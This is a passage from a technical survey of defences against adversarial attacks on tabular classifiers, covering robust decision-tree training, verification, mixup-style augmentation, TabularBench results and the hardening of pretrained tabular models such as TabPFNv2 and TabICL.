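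### Robust splitting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, built this idea into ordinary decision trees and XGBoost. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, let each value move by up to ε, and choose the feature j and threshold η that

maximise over j and η [ minimum over allowed changes of score(j, η) ].

Here a higher score means a better split. The minimum score is hard to find because every row near the threshold can fall on either side. With 30 such rows there are about a billion arrangements, and the algorithm would have to repeat the search for every candidate threshold. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four arrangements.

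1. Sort the rows by one feature and take a candidate threshold.
2. Find the rows within ε of it.
3. Score the split with those rows left in place, all moved to the left, all moved to the right, and all swapped to the opposite side. Keep the lowest score.
4. Repeat for every threshold and feature, and choose the split whose lowest score is highest.
5. Do the same within each of the two new groups.

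In the worked example, swapping the three borrowers gives the true worst case, 0.42. The shortcut can miss the worst case when an attacker does the most harm by moving only some of the nearby rows.

Chen and colleagues tested the XGBoost version on 11 datasets, some of which contain images. They measured the smallest change to any feature that would reverse a prediction, averaged over the test rows. These are three of the tabular results.

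| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → robust | Smallest change, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| Cod-RNA (genetic sequences) | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

Clean accuracy fell on seven of the 11 datasets, by 0.1 to 8.5 percentage points, stayed the same on two and rose on two. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that robust splitting can improve accuracy by avoiding thresholds in crowded regions, where random noise in the training data matters most, but the two gains came from the smallest test sets and each amounts to about two rows. On several datasets, the robust model also needed deeper trees.

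### GROOT and faster splits

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search over arrangements with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, uses the fact that a split is useless when it sends the same share of each class to the left. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of repayers and defaulters in the group, and let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers that are certain to go left. The attacker does most harm by sending y more repayers and x more defaulters left so that

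(L₀ + y) / N₀ = (L₁ + x) / N₁,

or as close to equality as the movable rows allow. At the threshold of 19.5, four of the five repayers are certain to go left, and up to one more repayer and two defaulters can join them. The attacker gets the shares closest with y = 0 and x = 2, which puts 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters on the left. The formula takes the same time to evaluate however many rows are near the threshold.

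GROOT also tests thresholds ε above and below each row's value, where an attacker becomes able or unable to move the row across the threshold. For a categorical feature, it tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups. That is practical for ten categories, which have 511 possible divisions, but not for 50.

The user can set a separate range for each feature, such as fixing it, allowing it only to rise, or letting it fall by up to 0.1 and rise by up to 0.3. The user can also let only the critical class move. Another setting, ρ, is the share of movable rows that actually move. If only one of the three borrowers near 19.5 changed their ratio, the worst-case impurity there would be 0.17, the same as at 15. A lender that expects few attacks could therefore keep a more accurate threshold.

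Vos and Verwer compared single trees with at most four levels of splits on 14 small datasets, letting every feature change by 0.1. Under the worst attack, ordinary trees classified 56% of rows correctly on average, compared with 75% for Chen and colleagues' four-arrangement method and 77% for both GROOT and TREANT. GROOT was about 100 times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that solves an optimisation problem at each split. In the published version, Vos and Verwer (2021) extended GROOT to random forests and reported training times of seconds to minutes, compared with hours for earlier methods.

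All these algorithms build a tree greedily, one split at a time, so the finished tree may not be the most robust possible. Vos and Verwer's later work, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), optimises the whole tree at once.

### Boosted trees with a guarantee

A boosted model adds the scores of many trees, so its robustness depends on how the trees combine. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) choose each new tree by considering the worst case for the whole ensemble so far.

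The simplest case uses *stumps*, which are trees with a single split. Suppose an applicant earns $41,000 and can misstate this by up to $2,000 in either direction. Two stumps use income, and the model approves the loan if their total score is positive.

| Stump's threshold | Score below it | Score at or above it | Score at $41,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $43,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

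The original total is 1.2. Reporting $39,000 lowers it to 0.2, and reporting $43,000 lowers it to 0.6. The worst case is 0.2, so no allowed change can reverse the approval. If other stumps use other features, the algorithm finds the worst case for each feature separately and adds the results. This gives the exact answer under an L∞ budget, because changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

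Deeper trees combine features, so this separation no longer works. Andriushchenko and Hein instead add up the worst score each tree could give. For the two stumps, this would give −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, as if the applicant could report an income both below $40,000 and at least $43,000. The sum is a cautious bound, so the approval is safe whenever it is positive and may still be safe when it is negative, as in this example.

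Training repeats these steps.

1. Calculate the bound for every row under the current ensemble.
2. Build a new tree, choosing each split and its scores to minimise the loss at the bound.
3. Prune the tree so that adding it is certain to lower the bound on the total training loss.
4. Add the tree to the ensemble.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared their boosted trees with three alternatives. The table gives the error on clean rows, then the error under the worst possible attack, both in percent. The attack budgets were 0.3 for breast cancer, 0.05 for diabetes and 0.025 for Cod-RNA.

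| Training method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Cod-RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 / 81.0 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 3.4 / 37.6 |
| Adding attacked rows | 0.0 / 27.0 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 10.9 / 24.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.7 / 13.1 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 10.2 / 24.2 |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.7 / 6.6 | 27.3 / 35.7 | 6.9 / 21.3 |

Their method had the lowest error under attack on all three datasets and on five image tasks. The loss in clean accuracy ranged from zero on breast cancer to 4.6 percentage points on diabetes. The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks because about 35% of the patients in that dataset have diabetes, so a model that predicted "no diabetes" for everyone would have an error of about 35% with or without an attack.

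Training takes longer than with XGBoost. If the number of rows doubles, the worst-case training time roughly quadruples, whereas XGBoost's slightly more than doubles.

### Adding altered rows instead

A simpler option is to keep the tree-building algorithm unchanged and add attacked rows to its training data. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph did this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), using a method they called *adversarial boosting*. Before adding each tree, they attacked the current ensemble and added the successful examples to the data. They generated more than 11 million examples and made a handwritten-digit classifier harder to evade without reducing its accuracy.

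Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted model against changes to a small number of pixels, an L0 attack. Chen and colleagues point out that this made it easier to fool than the ordinary model under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. They suggest the reason is that a boosted model keeps its early trees, which it built before the later attacks existed and which can remain weak points. In a neural network, by contrast, every new batch of attacked rows can change all the weights.

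Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison supports this account. They trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked rows in every round, but the error under attack on the breast cancer dataset was 27.0%, about four times that of their own method. They attribute this to the attack, which may miss the worst change, so training against it can underestimate the real loss.

Adding altered rows can also make a model more sensitive. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that generated attack rows made a single decision tree much less stable under harmless random noise. The method is still useful when no splitting formula fits the attack. In the payment-fraud study described earlier, Melo and colleagues used it to protect a boosted model against attackers who change several linked features.

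### An independent comparison

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) tested these methods on six datasets, using at most 10,000 rows from each. They tuned every model for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, both in percent, followed by training time.

| Method | Payment fraud | Malware prediction | German Credit |
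|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77 / 10 / 0.3 s | 58 / 41 / 0.6 s | 73 / 70 / 0.04 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76 / 3 / 2.2 s | 56 / 45 / 1.9 s | 69 / 66 / 0.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 77 / 76 / 2.5 s | 59 / 58 / 3.2 s | 70 / 69 / 0.6 s |
| Forest, Chen and colleagues | 76 / 73 / 2.2 s | 60 / 57 / 4.1 s | 74 / 71 / 0.2 s |
| Boosted trees, Chen and colleagues | 74 / 41 / 3.1 s | 59 / 46 / 14 s | 73 / 70 / 0.4 s |
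| Boosted stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein | 78 / 78 / 2,823 s | 60 / 60 / 442 s | 73 / 72 / 15 s |

On the fraud and malware data, the robust forests and stumps became much more robust and lost almost no clean accuracy. The budgets help explain this. Gerlach and colleagues chose budgets at which an attack would reverse about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, and the budget for the fraud data was only 0.00015. The ordinary forest in the table lost far more than 10%, so it probably had many thresholds extremely close to rows. Moving such a threshold slightly can make it robust without changing how it classifies the original data, as in the worked example with a very small ε.

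In the same comparison, Chen and colleagues' 2019 boosted trees did not consistently improve robustness. Gerlach and colleagues do not know why, although the same idea worked well in a random forest. The stumps were the most robust on the fraud and malware data, but they took about 1,100 times as long as GROOT to train on the fraud data.

The German Credit results are close to the 70% accuracy a lender would get by approving every applicant. A forest trained on randomly perturbed rows had the highest clean accuracy on this dataset, 78%, but its accuracy under attack was only 50%, lower than the ordinary forest's. Training on random changes was therefore a poor substitute for training on worst-case ones.

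Gerlach and colleagues replaced categories with numbers, so a change from one loan purpose to another could count as small or large depending on the order in which the purposes were listed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about attackers who mainly change categories.

### Proving that no attack exists

The worst case for a single tree is easy to find by listing the leaves that a row can reach within the budget and checking whether any gives the wrong prediction. It is harder to find for an ensemble because the row must reach a combination of leaves, one in each tree, whose scores add up to the wrong answer.

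Kantchelian and colleagues express the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each test in the trees, such as "income is below $40,000", has a variable that is 1 if the altered row passes and 0 if it fails. Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the row ends there. The program has four requirements.

- Tests on the same feature must agree. An income below $40,000 is also below $43,000.
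- The row must end in exactly one leaf of each tree.
- The leaf must match the tests on the path to it.
- The total score of the chosen leaves must give the wrong class.

A solver can look for the smallest change that meets these requirements, or check whether any change within ε does. If it proves that none does, no attack within ε can reverse the prediction for that row. The guarantee covers only the rows checked and the changes allowed.

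Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. An ensemble of 100 trees with 64 leaves each has 64¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the time can still grow very fast. For one handwritten-digit model, Andriushchenko and Hein's exact check took 5.5 days and found an error under attack of 12.5%, while their cautious bound took 4.6 seconds and gave 15.8%. Gerlach and colleagues found that robust forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

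Another approach is to train ensembles whose robustness is easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) prunes an ensemble until thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget apart. In the stump example, the thresholds are $3,000 apart, so someone who can move by $2,000 either way may be able to reach both. If they were more than $4,000 apart, nobody could reach both, and adding up each tree's worst case would give the ensemble's exact worst case. The pruned ensembles lost a limited amount of accuracy and were usually more robust. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies the idea to boosted trees.

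Exact checks can also show that a model is less fragile than expected. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used one on two network intrusion detectors after simpler attacks had barely affected them. At ε = 0.5, the solver proved that the random forest would still detect at least 98.8% of the tested flows and XGBoost at least 99.3%. Undefended tree ensembles did much worse in the credit and phishing tests described earlier, so a team should test its own model before adding a defence.

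### When features do not move independently

Robust splitting, GROOT and provably robust boosting all let each feature change within its own range, independently of the others. Kireev and colleagues point out that this assumption is common in work on tabular attacks and ignores the total cost of changing several features. For home loans, they set the cost of falsifying car ownership, housing or occupation at $100 each. An applicant with $100 can afford only one of these changes, but a tree trained with a separate range for each feature would be trained to resist all three at once. This may reduce clean accuracy to protect against a $300 attack that the applicant cannot afford.

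Narrower ranges would not solve this, because a categorical feature such as occupation cannot change by a fraction. TREANT allows a shared budget, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules that describe the attacker.

Separate ranges also leave out relationships between features. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example that total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. Robust training might guard a tree against an impossible row in which both debts rise and the total falls. A mixed-integer program can include a linear rule like this one, so a lender could at least exclude such rows when verifying the finished model.

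## Training on interpolated rows

Interpolation skips the costly search for damaging changes that adversarial training needs. It builds new training rows from pairs of existing ones, at almost no extra cost. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the best-known form, which averages two rows and their labels:

new row = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

new label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one borrower defaulted (label 0), another repaid (label 1), and λ is 0.75.

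| | Income | Debt-to-income ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First borrower | $40,000 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second borrower | $60,000 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mixed row | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a label of 0.25, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 25% chance of repayment. That prediction gives a loss of 0.56, while a prediction of 60% gives 0.81. A neural network can train on the fractional label directly. For boosted trees, the row can go into the data twice, once with label 0 and weight 0.75 and once with label 1 and weight 0.25.

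Training draws the mixing weight λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. With a small α, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so the new rows stay near real ones. As α approaches 0, mixup turns into standard training.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tried mixup on six small public tables. Clean error fell from 16.3% to 15.2% on phishing data and from 57.6% to 48.0% on Arcene, a cancer dataset, and did not rise on any of the six. But some of the improvement may come from weak baselines, since the networks made only ten passes through the data. On Iris, where simple models usually get about 5% of the flowers wrong, the error was 21.3% without mixup and 17.3% with it.

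### Categories and domain constraints

Averaging makes no sense for categories. If the first borrower rents and the second owns, their housing columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the mixed row has (0.75, 0.25), which matches neither category. Numerical codes are worse because the average can be the code for an unrelated category. If 1 stands for a car loan, 2 for a home loan and 3 for a medical loan, averaging a car loan and a medical loan gives the code for a home loan.

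Interpolation can also break relationships between features. The two borrowers above owe $12,000 and $6,000, so a debt column in the mixed row would hold their weighted average, $10,500. Dividing that by the mixed income of $45,000 gives a ratio of 0.233, but the mixed row has 0.25. Interpolation does preserve linear rules. For example, if the hostname is no longer than the web address in both rows, the same is true of any average of them. It generally doesn't preserve whole-number types or formulas that multiply or divide features.

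One remedy is to average later, inside the network. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, do this in five steps.

1. Pick a layer of the network at random.
2. Run two batches of examples through the network as far as that layer.
3. Average the layer's outputs for each pair, and average the labels with the same weight.
4. Run the averaged values through the remaining layers.
5. Calculate the loss and update all the weights, including those before the chosen layer.

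Interpolating rows at a hidden layer avoids inputs that are part "rents" and part "owns", because the network has already turned those categories into learned numbers. This requires excluding the input from the layers where interpolation can happen, although the original method allows it. Verma and colleagues developed the method on images, where categorical features are not a problem.

The other remedy is to swap whole features instead of averaging them. *CutMix* originally pasted a patch of one image into another. In the tabular version that Simonetto and colleagues built for TabularBench, a new row takes a random half of its features from one row and the other half from another row of the same class. Every value therefore comes from a real row, and the new row keeps the class label the two rows share.

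Swapping values between rows may still produce a wrong combination. Suppose one defaulter earned $30,000 and borrowed $5,000, while another earned $120,000 and borrowed $60,000. A swap can create a row labeled "defaulted" for someone who earns $120,000 and borrows $5,000, though that person would probably repay. Swapping can also break linear rules that averaging preserves, for example by pairing a 30-character hostname with a 25-character address that should contain it.

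### When the averaged label is wrong

Mixup assumes that the label changes evenly along the line between two rows. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) studied two ways this assumption fails on tables with few features.

The first is that a mixed row can conflict with real rows. Suppose patients with very low or very high blood pressure tend to die and those in between tend to survive. Averaging a patient with very low pressure and one with very high pressure gives a patient with normal pressure and the label "died". Sohn and colleagues removed every mixed row whose nearest real neighbour had a different label from both of the rows it was mixed from. On 24 of 38 datasets with three or more classes, this raised mixup's accuracy by more than one percentage point, and on the other 14 the difference was at most one point. In a two-class problem such as credit, their test can only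 remove rows mixed from a pair in the same class, and row CutMix uses only such pairs.

The second failure is that real classes often change over more abruptly than a straight line. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of 0 and 1 on some feature, each with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. The probability that a row at λ belongs to the second class is

1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − 0.5)/σ²)).

At a mixing weight of 0.25, the S-shaped label is 0.06, while mixup's straight-line label is 0.25. Sohn and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in logistic regression on 160 datasets. The models trained with S-shaped labels were more accurate on 87 datasets, equally accurate on 23 and less accurate on 50.

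Mixup lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 to 12.4 points on five real datasets that Sohn and colleagues picked to illustrate the problem. Their remedy, GenLabel, estimates how the rows of each class are distributed and relabels each mixed row with the resulting class probabilities. They tested it on 109 datasets where these estimates fitted well. GenLabel beat ordinary mixup by more than half a point on 60% of them and lost by more than half a point on 23%. Against standard training, the figures were 38% and 31%, so most of GenLabel's gain comes from repairing the harm done by mixup.

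Label conflicts are more serious still in regression, according to earlier work that Sohn and colleagues cite. Averaging a two-day hospital stay with a 30-day one gives a 16-day stay for a patient who may resemble neither. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *C-Mixup*, reduce the problem by preferring partners with similar labels. The chance of pairing row i with row j is proportional to

exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / 2σ²),

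where σ is now a setting that controls how close the labels should be. With σ = 5 days, a patient who stayed four days is about seven times as likely to be paired with one who stayed five days as with one who stayed 14. C-Mixup aims at better predictions on new data, not at resistance to an attacker.

### Why averaging can reduce sensitivity

Consider a mixed row that lies a small fraction t of the way from row x to another row r. The model's score f changes by about t times its slope in that direction, ∇f(x)·(r − x). With the usual loss for two classes, one of the terms that mixup adds to the loss is approximately

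½ × average of t² × p(1 − p) × average over r of [∇f(x)·(r − x)]²,

where p is the predicted probability. Training can shrink this term by flattening the model between rows. Linjun Zhang and colleagues developed the analysis in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (2021).

The penalty applies only to slopes in the direction of other rows. Suppose income and tax, both standardised, always rise and fall together, so any two rows differ by the same amount in both. This example compares two models under an L∞ budget of 0.2.

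| Score | Slope when both features rise by 1 | Largest shift an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × income + 0.5 × tax | 1 | 0.2 |
| income − tax | 0 | 0.4 |

Mixup penalises the first model but not the second, although the second is twice as sensitive. An attacker can exploit that sensitivity by raising income and lowering tax, a combination that interpolating between training rows never produces. If a domain constraint ties tax to income, the attacker cannot make this change, and mixup's failure to penalise the second model matters less. Mixup might therefore protect models trained on some tables better than it protects image models, but this needs to be tested with a constrained attack.

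Sohn and colleagues prove a more formal link for logistic regression and simple neural networks. If the model makes no training errors and each class forms a tight cluster, then, to a second-order approximation, the mixup loss is higher than the loss under an L2 attack of a certain size, so reducing the mixup loss also limits the loss under attack. The attack size is the product of a constant below one-third, the length of the shortest row, and the smallest absolute cosine between any row and the model's gradient at that row. In logistic regression, a row close to the decision boundary has a cosine close to zero. If the shortest row has length 2 and one row has a cosine of 0.01, the result covers only attacks smaller than 0.007, which is of little practical use.

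Early experiments on images are consistent with this. Under a single-step attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Verma and colleagues measured an accuracy of 36.3% after standard training, 71.5% after mixup and 77.5% after Manifold Mixup. A network adversarially trained with seven-step PGD reached 56.1%. But Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to stronger, multi-step attacks such as PGD. Verma and colleagues had not expected full robustness, because the method covers only some directions around each example. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured an error of 99.9% without mixup and 99.6% with it under an attack of ten small steps.

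These results are from 2017 and 2018 and are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a method that fails against PGD can score higher on a single-step test than one designed to withstand PGD.

For logistic regression, a single-step attack is the worst case under an L∞ budget, so the test is more informative. Sohn and colleagues report that GenLabel raised mixup's accuracy under such an attack by 5 to 15 points. That range comes from the 16 datasets on which GenLabel did best, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

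### Interpolated adversarial training

Mixup mainly helps clean accuracy and adversarial training often harms it, so combining them is an obvious idea. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) does this in four steps for each batch.

1. Apply mixup, or Manifold Mixup, to the unaltered examples and calculate the loss.
2. Attack the original examples, for instance with PGD.
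3. Apply the same kind of mixing to the attacked examples, with their original labels, and calculate the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

On CIFAR-10, clean error was 4.43% with standard training, 12.32% with adversarial training and 6.45% with adversarial training combined with interpolation. Interpolation reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 2.0. Lamb and colleagues report that robustness stayed at the level of ordinary adversarial training, even against PGD attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

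They offer two explanations. Adversarial training may need more data to reach a given clean accuracy, and mixing supplies new examples. Mixing may also stop the network from storing details unrelated to the class. To measure how much of this detail each trained network stored, they froze its internal features and trained a small network on them to predict random labels for 10,000 examples, which is easier if the features preserve details specific to each example. The small network predicted 92% of the random labels correctly after standard training, 97% after adversarial training and 71% after adversarial training with Manifold Mixup.

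The order of mixing and attacking matters. In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) describe earlier work that mixed images first and then attacked the mixture, which did worse than well-tuned adversarial training alone. Their method alters both images together, looking for the changes that most worsen the prediction on the mixture. They report higher accuracy under strong attacks on two image datasets. They also note that an attack can push an example towards its partner, so the averaged label no longer matches the mixture.

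For tables, it seems better to attack rows before interpolating them. The search then starts from a real row, where rules about loan terms or packet sizes still apply, rather than from a blended row that might describe someone as partly a tenant. But the gain in clean accuracy may not carry over to tables. Lamb and colleagues used only image datasets, and TabularBench, the largest comparison of defences for tabular networks, includes neither mixup nor interpolated adversarial training. Plain mixup often lowers accuracy on small tables, so a lender would have to run the comparison on its own data.

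### Swapped and generated rows in TabularBench

TabularBench tests row CutMix and five generators that learn to produce artificial rows. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train one network to generate rows and another to tell them from real ones. TVAE compresses rows and reconstructs them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on each other. Simonetto and colleagues enlarged each dataset 100-fold and gave every training batch equal numbers of real and new rows. For adversarial training, they attacked half of the real rows and half of the new ones.

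These are the results on phishing data for the TabTransformer network, all with adversarial training.

| New rows | Clean accuracy | Recall, clean → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.9% → 56.7% |
| CutMix | 90.0% | 85.0% → 40.3% |
| CTGAN | 91.6% | 93.0% → 66.0% |
| TVAE | 92.5% | 93.4% → 61.2% |
| WGAN | 92.1% | 92.7% → 56.9% |
| GOGGLE | 91.5% | 91.7% → 54.1% |
| TableGAN | 91.9% | 89.8% → 40.9% |

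CutMix lowered the network's clean accuracy by 3.1 points and also made it less robust. Among the methods that made the network more robust, TVAE lowered clean accuracy the least, by 0.6 points, and raised recall under attack by 4.5 points. On the same data, CutMix did help another network, RLN, whose recall under attack rose from 56.2% to 60.8% with no change in clean accuracy.

Simonetto and colleagues write that CutMix was often the best augmentation, in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. Their detailed results do not support this for robustness, because with adversarial training CutMix does not have the highest recall under attack in any of the 20 combinations.

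Some of the gains in recall come simply from flagging more rows. STG's credit results, again with adversarial training, are an extreme case. The share of borrowers flagged can be calculated from the published recall and precision.

| New rows | Recall on defaulters under attack | Borrowers flagged, clean data | Clean accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 8% | 78.8% | 0.679 |
| CutMix | 36.2% | 19% | 75.8% | 0.703 |
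| TVAE | 67.8% | 45% | 62.5% | 0.706 |
| CTGAN | 81.2% | 63% | 50.5% | 0.700 |

CTGAN appears to make STG almost seven times as robust, but the resulting model flags nearly two-thirds of all borrowers. Measured by AUC, all three kinds of new rows improved the ranking of borrowers slightly and by similar amounts. Most of the difference in recall comes from the models' different cut-offs.

The same problem affects two of the benchmark's general findings. Simonetto and colleagues name CTGAN as the best augmentation for clean performance. For the adversarially trained TabTransformer on credit data, CTGAN raised recall from 73.8% to 80.3%, but accuracy fell from 59.0% to 52.6% and AUC from 0.711 to 0.694. They also find that clean and robust performance are correlated after adversarial training, at 0.76 on credit data compared with 0.15 after standard training. Both are measured as recall on defaulters,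 so a model that flags more borrowers tends to do better on both.

### New rows without adversarial training

Adding new rows to the training data rarely protects a network without adversarial training. On phishing data, TabTransformer's recall under attack was 8.9% after standard training, 25.3% with CTGAN rows, and 1.8% with CutMix rows. Adversarial training without new rows raised it to 56.7%. On credit data, RLN's recall under attack stayed below 1% with every kind of new row.

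Simonetto and colleagues report that standard training with GOGGLE or CTGAN rows can outperform adversarial training alone on phishing data. In their detailed results, CTGAN rows do so only for TabNet, and GOGGLE rows don't for any network. TabNet's recall under attack was 94.8% with CTGAN rows and 91.8% with adversarial training. Both models had a clean accuracy of about 70% because they flagged roughly 80% of all links. With WGAN rows, recall under attack was 95.2% and clean accuracy was 61.2%.

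The results on the botnet data are more convincing. After standard training, TabNet had zero recall under attack, and after adversarial training alone, its recall was only 0.2% even before any attack. When it was trained with TableGAN or WGAN rows and no adversarial training, its recall was about 95% both before and under attack, and its MCC on clean data was 0.97.

That result may not hold against the longer MOEVA search that defeated RLN and VIME on the same data. The benefit also depends on the network, since training with WGAN rows lowered VIME's recall under attack from 40.8% to 22.9%.

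Generated rows can make a network collapse, too. After standard training with WGAN rows, TabNet predicted that every borrower in the credit data would repay. Simonetto and colleagues compared those rows with rows from TableGAN and CTGAN to look for a fault, but statistical tests showed no pattern peculiar to WGAN. A classifier trained to tell WGAN rows from TableGAN rows did no better than chance. Inspecting the generated rows would therefore not have predicted the collapse, but it is obvious from the trained model's MCC of 0.

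## Hardening pretrained tabular models

The defences described so far work by changing how a model trains on a bank's or hospital's own data. TabPFN and TabICL skip that training and read labelled rows as context instead. Their developers train them once, mostly on artificial datasets. A prediction has the form

f(x | C, θ),

where x is the new row, C is the context and θ is the network's weights. A defender can therefore harden either the weights or the context.

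### From context to prediction

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that a simple rule closely approximates TabPFNv2's predictions. In the tenth of its 12 layers, the network gives each context row an attention weight, which is larger for rows it treats as similar to the new one. Adding up the weights in each class gives roughly the model's predicted probabilities. When the researchers made all the weights equal, average accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

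TabICLv2 turns each row into a list of numbers. Its predictions are close to those of a rule that averages the lists for each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. That rule was 85.4% accurate across 49 datasets, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

Under the voting rule, a defence could change the model's weights or its context. Suppose that, for an applicant who will default, TabPFNv2 puts 70% of its attention on past defaulters and 30% on people who repaid. If the applicant overstates their income and the split becomes 40% to 60%, the prediction switches to repayment. New weights could make the attention depend less on income. A new context could include defaulters who had overstated their income in the same way, so that the altered application resembles some rows labelled "defaulted".

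### Adversarial fine-tuning

Djilani and colleagues tried both approaches. *Adversarial fine-tuning* keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, but the model also needs a context during training.

1. Divide the labelled rows into groups.
2. Treat one group as the rows to predict and the others as context.
3. Attack the rows in the chosen group.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered rows.
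5. Repeat for each group, then divide the rows differently and start again.

Changing the groups stops the model from adapting to a single context. After training, the user uses the new weights with the original context.

### Adversarial in-context learning

*Adversarial in-context learning* leaves the weights alone and looks for a better context:

minimise over C′ the average of [ maximum over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′ | C′, θ), y) ].

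A(x) is the set of allowed versions of row x, and C′ is the context after allowed changes to its rows, with their labels unchanged. The method approximates this objective in five steps.

1. Make a working copy of the context and divide the original and the copy into the same five groups.
2. Take the original rows of one group, and use the other four groups of the working copy as context.
3. Attack the chosen rows.
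4. Put the altered rows into the working copy, with their correct labels.
5. Repeat for each group, then divide the rows differently and start again.

Each attack starts from the original row, so the changes cannot build up beyond the budget over repeated rounds.

The method selects altered rows that fool the model, on the assumption that they will also be useful as examples. Djilani and colleagues prove that the context converges, but the proof assumes that each replacement lowers the expected loss under attack on separate validation rows, which is most of what a user would want to know. They suggest enforcing this assumption by checking the loss after each replacement and trying a smaller change if it has not fallen.

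### What the two defences achieved

The experiments used the credit, phishing and intensive-care data from TabularBench. They excluded the botnet and malware data, which exceeded both models' limit of 500 features. Hardening used a perturbation budget of 0.3 and ran for up to 20 passes through the data. The context held up to 10,000 rows and the attacks had a budget of 0.5, as in the tests of undefended models.

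The table shows the results when the hardening used CAA, which combines CAPGD and MOEVA. Each cell gives recall on the critical class before and after a CAA attack, in percent, followed by the MCC on unaltered data.

| Model and defence | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 59.7 → 9.0; 0.254 | 97.1 → 25.2; 0.928 | 70.7 → 30.8; 0.430 |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuning | 62.7 → 12.0; 0.252 | 97.2 → 31.2; 0.927 | 73.3 → 31.1; 0.423 |
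| TabPFNv2, new context | 60.4 → 41.2; 0.250 | 96.2 → 69.4; 0.906 | 70.7 → 51.5; 0.425 |
| TabICL, none | 59.6 → 10.2; 0.255 | 96.7 → 20.2; 0.928 | 75.5 → 30.5; 0.420 |
| TabICL, fine-tuning | 54.4 → 20.4; 0.251 | 96.6 → 22.6; 0.931 | 71.6 → 32.2; 0.440 |
| TabICL, new context | 60.3 → 39.6; 0.254 | 97.3 → 75.6; 0.914 | 76.2 → 54.7; 0.394 |

Changing the context raised recall under attack by 21 to 55 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 10 points in one case and by 6 points or less in the others. The new context reduced MCC in every case, by at most 0.026. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 2.1 points, for TabICL on the intensive-care data.

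Flagging many more rows had inflated some of the TabularBench results, but it did not produce these gains. The published recall and precision imply that TabPFNv2 flagged about 35% of borrowers with its original context and 36% with the hardened one. The largest increase was for TabICL on the intensive care data, from about 20% of patients to 22%.

Djilani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did so little because these models rely more on their context than on their weights for new tasks. Another possibility is that the weights barely changed, since the learning rate started at only 0.000001. On a fourth dataset, about home-equity credit, fine-tuning slightly lowered recall under attack for both models. Changing the context raised that recall from 0.3% to 35.4% for TabPFNv2 and from 10.9% to 40.8% for TabICL.

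### The attack used for hardening matters

Hardening with only CAPGD, a gradient attack, produced much smaller gains. On phishing data, the resulting context raised TabPFNv2's recall under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its recall under CAA only from 25.2% to 25.9%. Testing with CAPGD alone would therefore have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

| TabPFNv2's context | Credit, recall under CAA | Phishing | Intensive care |
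|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| Hardened with CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| Hardened with CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |

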